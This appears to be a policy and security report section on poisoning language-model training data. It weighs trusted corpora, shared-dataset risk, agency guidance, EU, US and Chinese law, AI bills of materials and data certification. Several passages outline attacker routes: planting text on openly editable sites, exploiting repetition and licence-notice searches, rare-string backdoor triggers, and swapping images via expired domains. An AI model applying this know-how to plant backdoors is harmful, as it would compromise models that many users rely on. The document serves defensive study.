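Licensing rules can even favour sites that anyone can write to, because these sites often require contributors to accept an open licence. About 41% of the tokens in Comma's main training mixture came from sites where strangers contribute much of the text: 13.5% from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, 13.0% from public code repositories, 8.6% from Wikipedia and its sister projects, and 6.1% from GitHub discussions. These sites have moderators, and GitHub requires an account, so an attacker would face more resistance than on a neglected blog. But a subtle error in an answer about a rarely used program might stay up for years.

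Repetition could make each planted document more effective. Comma was trained on the Wikipedia and Stack Exchange text six times. If a model learned as much from rereading a document as from reading a new one, 42 documents repeated six times would have about the same effect as 250 different ones. Souly and colleagues used distinct documents rather than repeated ones, so it's not clear how well repetition would work. Planted documents may also matter more in the last stage of Comma's training, because less training follows that could weaken their effect. Stack Exchange, public code and Wikimedia projects supplied 47% of the tokens in that stage.

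Searching for licence notices gives poisoners another opening. Nguyen and colleagues started with lists of government sites and sites with known licences, then added web pages that contained terms such as "CC-BY-SA", which a poisoner can put on a page in seconds. Kandpal and colleagues also searched Common Crawl for licence notices, but checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept only those that applied an open licence to everything. This would exclude a newly created site unless it was very large, but not necessarily a stranger's comment on an approved site.

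Some sources are much harder to tamper with. Nobody can add a paragraph to a book printed in 1910, although someone could alter the scan or the downloaded file. Court decisions, patents and parliamentary records also have few authors an attacker could impersonate. However, these sources tend to make poor training data on their own. Patents made up 36% of the Common Pile by size after filtering, but the team reduced them to 4% of Comma's mixture because their language is repetitive and unlike ordinary English. KL3M, which consists almost entirely of government documents, scored 7.5 points below FineWeb in the controlled comparison.

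That gap is probably the closest available estimate, though a crude one, of how much worse a model would perform if trained on a corpus with few outside contributors. KL3M covers few subjects and was not designed to resist poisoning. A security-minded curator could add textbooks, edited newspapers and reference works, which would probably narrow the gap.

All these experiments measured what the models could do, but none planted poison at a source to test whether the selection process would keep it out. A direct test could estimate, for each source, the chance that a stranger's text would reach the finished corpus, using the method that Graf and colleagues applied to web comments.

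### When everyone trusts the same corpus

The most serious objection to trusted datasets is that a corpus everyone uses would be an ideal target for a watering-hole attack. An attacker would no longer have to guess which pages a developer might collect, and one successful poisoning could affect the whole industry.

Suppose ten developers use ten separate sources, each with a 5% chance of containing effective poison. Alternatively, all ten use one well-guarded corpus with a 1% chance:

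| | Ten separate sources | One shared corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of poisoned developers | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one is poisoned | 40% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten are poisoned | about 1 in 10 trillion | 1% |

The shared corpus is safer for each developer, but it makes all the models far more likely to fail at once. Such a failure could do more harm than ten separate ones, because users would have no clean model to switch to. The attacker would also gain more from poisoning a shared corpus and might try harder, so the chance of success could rise well above 1%.

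Sharing a corpus also helps defenders. Ten developers can split the work of checking it, and if one finds poison, it can warn the others. If the publisher releases a frozen snapshot with hashes, an outsider can't poison that snapshot by editing a source page later. But any poison added before the snapshot was taken stays in it.

The datasets that developers share today are mostly filtered versions of Common Crawl. Moving to one trusted corpus would therefore replace one common dependence with another. This might still be an improvement if the new corpus had stricter entry rules, but calling it "trusted" would not show that it did.

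### Languages, recent knowledge and money

Strict selection is hardest on languages with little suitable text. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) reports 154.56 billion tokens of openly licensed German from 41 sources. By the guideline of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 7.7 billion parameters. German is one of the world's best-documented languages, and most others would have far less. Only nine languages have at least 10 billion tokens each in Common Corpus, and 10 billion would be enough for a model with 500 million parameters.

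The Apertus project covers many more languages because it uses text from the open web. Yet Graf and colleagues warn that attackers could more easily flood the web in a language with few pages. Strict selection would therefore hurt speakers of smaller languages most, but without it they would also face a greater risk from poisoning. Local libraries, broadcasters and newspapers could supply more text that outsiders can't edit, but somebody would have to negotiate with each of them.

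Selected corpora can also go out of date. Kandpal and colleagues collected the Common Pile in late 2024, and they estimate that about half of its text dates from 2020 or later. Much of the cultural material in Common Corpus comes from the 19th century or earlier. *Dynaword* (2025) argues for datasets that people keep developing after release, and criticises earlier open collections for badly scanned text and processing that outsiders can't reproduce. Regular updates would keep a corpus current, but every update gives an attacker another chance to poison it. A publisher could reduce this risk by holding new material back for some months and releasing older, checked material as a separate version.

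Building a corpus also takes people and time. *The Common Pile v0.1*, an announcement by EleutherAI, which helped lead the project, reports two years of curation work and lists 12 partner organisations. Few small developers have the resources for this, but they can train on the finished corpus. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes TinyComma, a model with 1.8 billion parameters trained on the Common Pile. In its makers' tests, it did better than other models of about its size trained on openly licensed text.

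Free trusted datasets answer the objection that only rich developers could use trusted data, but they make the watering-hole problem worse. Large companies could buy or commission private datasets, while universities and small companies would all depend on the same few free ones. Public funding for several independent corpora would help with both problems. Such funding is plausible, since Germany's economy ministry paid for the Soofi project and Switzerland's public universities lead Apertus.

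### Live search

A model trained entirely on trusted text can still read the open web while answering a question. A carefully selected corpus might therefore make little difference to its answers about recent events.

Selection still helps keep falsehoods out of the model itself, where blocking a website can't remove them. It also protects against attacks that combine poisoned training data with live search. For example, a web page found through search could contain the rare string that triggered one of the backdoors in Hu's experiments. A model that had never learned the backdoor wouldn't react to the string in any special way, although the page could still mislead it with ordinary false claims or instructions.

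### Mixing sources and grading trust

A developer could draw on many independent sources, as a middle course between training on everything and training only on a closed collection. Common Corpus would add new material to a web dataset, because its overlap with FineWeb's 1,000 largest domains was under 2% of pages. Sources that cover the same facts can also correct one another. If one encyclopedia gave the wrong dose for a drug, medical papers in the corpus would probably contradict it.

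This doesn't work as well against a backdoor, because no other source mentions the trigger. Extra sources may even increase that risk. If each of 30 sources had a 1% chance of containing an effective backdoor, the chance that at least one did would be

1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%.

Diversity in training data protects the industry as a whole better than it protects a single developer. Ten developers with different data mixtures are unlikely to share the same backdoor, but each still has to vet every source it adds.

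The other option is to use less trusted text more sparingly instead of excluding it. Nguyen and colleagues already sort their sources into three tiers by legal risk: text with a clear open licence or in the public domain, code from repositories that appear to have open licences, and government material. Tiers based on security would rank some sources differently. Wikipedia is in the best legal tier because its licence is clear, but anyone can edit it. A newspaper's archive may be legally risky to copy but very difficult for an outsider to alter.

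A security ranking could consider who can write to a source, whether an editor approves changes, and how long the text has stood unchanged. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, which a developer might do by training on a randomly chosen half of them. An attacker who needed 250 documents in the final corpus would then have to get about 500 past the other filters. This is a modest gain, but the developer would keep half of the text from those pages and could still cover subjects that no edited source discusses.

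Stronger rules would make sense for the data a developer uses most intensively. For example, the developer could repeat a source six times only if strangers can't add to it or edit it, and could keep recently edited pages out of the last stage of pretraining. These rules would affect a small part of the corpus, so they should reduce the model's ability much less than excluding the web altogether would. They would also require the developer to record where each document came from.

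## Standards and laws on what counts as good training data

Developers can rank sources of training data by how easily strangers can change them, but security agencies, lawmakers and standards bodies have written other standards for good data. Some cover tampering, while others cover copyright, discrimination or what a government allows people to read. These documents are good evidence of what institutions agree on, but they don't reliably show what stops poisoning, because hardly anyone has tested the rules against an attack.

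### Advice from security agencies

The most specific advice is in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies draw heavily on the work of Carlini and colleagues and describe split-view and frontrunning poisoning as "viable threats". They say that anyone who publishes a link list should attach a hash to every item, download the items again from time to time, and remove or review any that have changed. They also say that users should check the hashes as they download and discard anything that doesn't match.

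A web crawl has no original copy to compare against, so the agencies adopt the suggestion by Carlini and colleagues to require many sites to agree. They advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it until there is a better way to establish trust. The advice is voluntary, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

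The agencies also say that curators should certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material when they publish it. They say buyers should consider demanding a certificate that the dataset contains no *known* compromised data, which is much easier to give. The agencies call filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical to prescribe precise methods, so a curator who certified a dataset as clean would have no agreed method to support that claim.

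Some of the advice is outdated. The agencies suggest adding clean data until the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues later found that more clean data does little to dilute a backdoor. The agencies also suggest treating a slow decline in a model's performance as ordinary drift and an abrupt change as a possible attack, but a dormant backdoor causes neither.

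Agencies from eight countries published further advice on 6 March 2026, in NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). They advise organisations to quarantine and test outside data before using it. According to a case study in the guidance, the 2025 joint report on AI data security "confirmed" that attackers are already poisoning training data. The 2025 report doesn't support this, because its sections on poisoning describe cheap methods that researchers had worked out, not recorded attacks.

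NIST calls its taxonomy of attacks voluntary guidance too. The taxonomy lists real cases of poisoning. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and somebody submitted near-copies of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, to make it misclassify them. All three systems kept learning from new submissions after release, so the attackers got quick results. None of these cases involved a pretraining corpus. NIST also recommends treating a model as an untrusted component and limiting the damage its output can do, which would help even when data vetting fails.

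### Binding rules in Europe

The EU's AI Act goes further because companies have to obey it. Article 10 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or credit decisions. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025) quotes its central requirement that training data be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 10* leaves out the qualification and gives the standard as "free of errors", which no large web corpus could meet.

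Providers must also document where the data came from and how they prepared it. According to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, they must also look for biases that could cause discrimination or endanger people, and identify gaps in the data. A provider could do all of this carefully and still train a backdoor into its model, because 250 poisoned documents do not measurably change how representative a corpus is.

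Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to have measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data, and it mentions data poisoning by name. It doesn't prescribe any particular measure, so a provider could choose hash checks, outlier detection or something else.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

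Most large language models are not in themselves high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, but the Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. This requirement took effect in August 2025, and providers of models already on the market at that date have until August 2027 to comply. Under the European Commission's template, providers must name the large public datasets they used, and most must also list the top 10% of crawled web domains by the amount of content taken. The summary can show that a developer used a certain encyclopedia, but not which version or whether anyone had checked it for tampering.

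### California and China

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, also relies on publication. A developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a description of its training data, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, the collection dates and the kinds of cleaning. The developer must also state whether the data includes copyrighted material, personal information or machine-generated data. The law sets no minimum quality, so a developer that trained on a poisoned dataset would comply by describing it accurately.

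China regulates the content of training data. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. These companies must use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and personal information, and work to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse.

TC260-003 (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, set numerical thresholds for training data. A company should assess each source before collecting from it, reject the source if more than 5% of its content is unlawful or "unhealthy", and check again after collection. Reviewers should also read a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the finished corpus, of which at least 96% must pass. A recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced the document in November 2025.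 It is formally voluntary, but regulators use these requirements to decide whether a company can launch a service to the public.

A limit of 5% is far too coarse to stop poisoning. Poison made up 0.00016% of the training data for the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained. If the poisoned documents were about as long as the others, a random sample of 4,000 would have roughly a 0.6% chance of including any. A reviewer who did see one might not reject it, because a page of gibberish or a false claim about a car maker breaks no censorship rule.

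### Standards that companies can adopt

ISO/IEC 5259 is a series of international standards on data quality for machine learning, published in 2024 and 2025. It defines characteristics such as accuracy, completeness, balance, representativeness and traceability, and explains how to measure and manage them. Companies can adopt it voluntarily or agree to it in a contract. The series gives buyers and sellers a common vocabulary, but an average quality score is a poor way to detect a few deliberately planted documents.

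The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, published its voluntary provenance standards in 2024. They specify 22 pieces of information in three groups, covering the dataset's source, its provenance, and the uses that its licence and consents allow. They suit a company that buys data from suppliers and wants to know who issued it, when, and under what conditions.

The table compares these documents with the G7's list for AI bills of materials, which the next part explains. "Partly" means that a document covers the subject only indirectly or incompletely.

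| Document | Binding? | Known origin | Unaltered copy | Lawful collection | Accuracy | Representative | Resists poisoning | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and partners | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| NIST taxonomy | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| G7 minimum elements | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| EU Articles 10 and 15(5) | From December 2027 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
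| EU training summary | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| California AB 2013 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| China's rules | Yes, with voluntary standards | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Data & Trust Alliance | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The institutions agree most about origin. All of them want a record of where data came from, but for different reasons. A copyright owner may be looking for an unlicensed book, and a security team for a page that strangers can edit. The institutions agree much less about poisoning. The detailed advice on it is voluntary, and the binding disclosure laws don't mention it.

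### Datasheets and AI bills of materials

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed that datasets come with a written description, as electronic components do. The makers answer questions about why they created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it should be used for and who will maintain it. One question asks whether the dataset relies on outside resources such as websites, and whether they are guaranteed to stay the same. Users of a link list like LAION-400M would have learned about the risk of split-view poisoning from an honest answer. The AI Act also mentions datasheets in its list of technical documents that providers of high-risk systems must prepare.

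People read datasheets, whereas an AI bill of materials is mainly for software. It extends the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that lets a company quickly find every product containing a part with a known flaw. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a minimum list of what an AI version should contain. For each dataset, there are ten entries:

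- **Identity:** its name, a description, its content and a unique identifier.
- **Origin and integrity:** its provenance, a hash, and the tools or earlier datasets it came from.
- **Character and terms:** its statistical properties, its sensitivity and its licence.

The provenance entry can cover the contributing organisations, the collection method and each step of cleaning and labelling. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, notes that the list will probably change as AI develops. The G7 group stresses that its list is voluntary and that a bill of materials can't secure a supply chain unless companies connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that a bill of materials could still help organisations meet some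 of their legal obligations.

A bill of materials works better for tracing flawed software than for tracing poisoned data. When researchers find a flaw in a program, they publish an identifier for it, and a scanner can search every bill of materials for the affected version. No comparable public register lists poisoned datasets, so a developer can search its records for a bad dataset only after hearing about it some other way.

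The records can also be wrong. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers usually write such descriptions by hand, so readers have to take their word for it. It also reports that few organisations use bills of materials, partly because the tools are immature and the records take effort to maintain. In one survey it cites, only about half of respondents were familiar with software bills of materials.

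A list may also lack a hash for the training data, where one matters most. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) adds six fields to CycloneDX, a common format for these lists. Three hold hashes, for the model, the software container it ran in and its results. The field for training data describes the source datasets and the conditions of access. If someone replaced the data, the new fields alone would not reveal it.

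### What a signature proves

Radanliev and colleagues warn that an attacker can forge an unsigned bill of materials. A digital signature prevents this in three steps:

1. The author computes a hash of the record.
2. The author's software combines the hash with a secret number, the private key, to produce the signature.
3. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits both the record and the key.

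Any change to a signed record makes the signature check fail, and someone without the private key can't produce a new signature that passes. The reader still needs to know whose key it is, so the NSA and its partners recommend certificate authorities, organisations that confirm who owns each key.

A valid signature therefore proves that the holder of a certain key signed a certain file, but not that the file is harmless. If a vandal changes a Wikipedia article just before a snapshot and the publisher signs that snapshot, the signature is valid, and correcting the vandal's edit in the signed file would invalidate it. An attacker could also steal the private key, or publish a poisoned dataset under a new name and sign it with their own key. As NCSC-NZ and its partners put it, verification does not cover modifications "made to the data prior to publishing".

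The G7 group's list separates a bill of materials' author from the component's producer, because they may be different organisations. Readers need to know which of them signed the bill. If an outside auditor signed it, the dataset's maker hasn't necessarily vouched for the data, and the auditor may have seen only the maker's own description.

Vandendriessche and colleagues tried to reduce reliance on the developer's word. A developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings to the team's platform, which then trains the model. The platform hashes all inputs and outputs, writes the bill of materials and signs it with its own key. Developers can't run their own code, because they could use it to falsify the record. In the team's tests, the platform reliably detected later changes to the files.

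This moves trust from the developer to whoever runs the platform, but it reduces flexibility. The prototype supports only a few standard tasks, such as classifying images, and the team says it isn't ready for real use. It also starts recording too late to stop poisoning at the source. If the uploaded dataset is already poisoned, the platform will still hash it correctly and sign an accurate record of the training run.

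Such a record becomes useful once someone discovers the attack. NIST describes a method called poison forensics, which traces a model's bad behaviour back to the training examples that caused it. A developer who has kept signed records could then look up the source of those examples and find every other model trained on it.

### One swapped image

An example makes the difference between these documents easier to see. Suppose a curator publishes a list of image links and captions. A year later, an attacker buys an expired domain from the list and replaces a photograph of a dog hosted there. A developer then downloads the images to train an image generator.

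| Document | What it would require or recommend | Would it catch the swap? |
|---|---|---|
| NSA and NIST guidance | The curator publishes a hash of each image, and the developer checks it | Yes |
| G7 minimum elements | Origin, licence and a hash of the dataset file | No, if the file is only a list of links |
| Datasheet | A statement about whether the linked images may change | No, but it would warn the developer |
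| Data & Trust Alliance | Issuer, dates, method of collection and permitted uses | No |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Measurements of accuracy and other qualities | Only if someone checks that image |
| EU Articles 10 and 15(5) | Control of errors and measures against poisoning, if the system is high-risk | Perhaps, depending on the measures |
| EU training summary | The name of a large dataset, or the main websites | No |
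| California AB 2013 | The sources and the dates of collection | No |
| China's rules | A check of each source and a sample for unlawful content | Almost certainly not |

The G7 entry is the most misleading result. The group gives "the hash over the dataset file" as its example of a dataset hash. For a link list, that file contains addresses and captions, which the attacker has not changed. The developer would see a matching hash and a valid signature even though a photograph had been replaced. If the developer instead hashed the images after downloading them, the record would contain an accurate hash of the wrong picture.

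The same entry becomes valuable if the list includes a hash of each original image. The signature on the list then protects the hashes, so an attacker who controls the website can't change them to match a substituted image. A curator can do this with existing tools, but the developer still has to check each downloaded image against its hash.

Checking samples would hardly help. Even if the attacker swapped 1,000 images in a list the size of LAION-400M, a random sample of 4,000 would have only about a 1% chance of including any of them. The reviewer might well reject a picture that didn't match its caption, but would probably assume it was an ordinary web error.

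The disclosure laws could help investigators after an attack. If they learned that the domain changed owners in March, a developer's published collection dates might show that the developer downloaded the list in January and was safe. But neither law requires developers to disclose the exact version of every dataset, so it would often remain uncertain whether a developer was affected.

### Disclosure against secrecy

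Developers and open-data groups disagree most about who should see this information. xAI sued California in December 2025 to block AB 2013, arguing that the law forces it to give away trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. A detailed list could show competitors which sources are worth collecting. It could also show attackers where to leave poisoned text, and Graf and colleagues made a similar point about open datasets and their published filters.

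The security argument for secrecy is weaker than the commercial one. Attackers already know that developers draw on Common Crawl and Wikipedia, so a summary that names those sources tells them little. A list of small, unusual sources would help an attacker more. Secrecy also hides mistakes, since outsiders can't search a private corpus as they searched LAION-5B.

Open-data groups want enough information for others to check or rebuild a dataset, but they disagree about how much is enough. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires a detailed description of all the training data, but lets developers withhold data that they can't legally share. Critics objected that nobody can properly study a model without the data itself. Publishers of open data also take a legal risk that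 companies avoid when they keep their data secret, since a copyright owner can search an open corpus for infringing copies.

Regulators differ on who should receive information about training data. The EU requires model providers to publish a summary that is comprehensive but not technically detailed, as a compromise between transparency and trade secrecy. Chinese companies must explain the source, scale and type of their training data to officials on request, but not to the public. The NSA and its partners want suppliers to give customers evidence that their filters work. Giving an independent auditor confidential access to the full list of sources and hashes might be the most useful arrangement for detecting poisoned data, but none of these laws requires it for general-purpose models.

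### Accuracy and political control

Nearly everyone wants accurate data, but people disagree about what is accurate. China's 5% limit on unlawful content covers fraud and pornography, but also incitement to subvert state power and material that harms the nation's honour. A truthful account of the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 could count against its source. Removing every such account would help a corpus comply with the limit but make it less accurate, even though the same rules ask for truthful and objective data.

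The American guidance also has a political element. Under the heading of statistical bias, the NSA and its partners cite a presidential order that requires government bodies to develop AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas." Statistical bias is a measurable error, such as a face-recognition system that fails more often on one group of people. Whether a text contains an engineered social agenda is a matter of opinion, and the guidance gives no way to measure it. Europe's Article 10 uses "bias" in a third sense, for patterns that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

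A single dataset could therefore pass as unbiased in one country and fail in another, even if no one has tampered with it. This matters for security because a government could describe removing unwelcome facts as protection against poisoning. Checks of origin and integrity are less open to this abuse, since political opponents who disagree about a file's contents can still compute the same hash and agree on whether the file has changed.

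Security and representativeness can conflict. The NSA and its partners advise using only authoritative sources as far as possible, while Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires data that represents the people a system will affect. Official and edited sources contain little text in many languages or from many communities, so a developer who used only those sources might not meet the Article 10 requirement.

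### Who would certify the data

No institution currently certifies web-scale training data as free of poison, and probably none could. NIST cites work by Khaddaj and colleagues showing that an inspector can't distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without making assumptions about the attack. For example, a phrase that always precedes a certain answer might be a trigger or a proverb. An inspector can therefore test for known kinds of poison but can't guarantee that the data is free of it.

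A certifier could make a narrower promise about procedure: that the developer recorded its sources, compared hashes, kept recent edits out and saved the corpus for later investigation. The candidates for this role all have drawbacks:

- **The curator or developer** knows the data best but has an interest in the result. The NSA and its partners describe the most reliable suppliers as those "who assure that they do everything possible" against poisoned data, which makes a supplier's own assurance the test of its reliability.
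- **A standards body** can define the procedure. A European committee known as JTC 21 is writing standards for the AI Act, and companies that follow an officially recognised one can presume that they comply. Its experts come largely from industry, and delays in this work were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.
- **A government agency** could have the power to inspect private data, but might also use it to control content. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a consumer protection agency could back a platform like theirs.

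Under the AI Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems will assess themselves, while outside bodies will examine many regulated products and some biometric systems. Developers generally favour self-assessment because it is cheaper and keeps their data private. Open-data groups can come closer to outside review because anyone may inspect what they publish, but volunteers rarely have the time or money to check billions of documents.

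If one agency approved one corpus, most developers would probably train on it, along with any backdoor it contained. Several certifiers that followed the same procedures but examined different datasets would avoid this, and disagreements between them might expose errors. They would need common rules for recording the origin and integrity of data, and the rules in existing documents are already largely consistent. The United States, the European Union and China would not have to agree on which texts are true.
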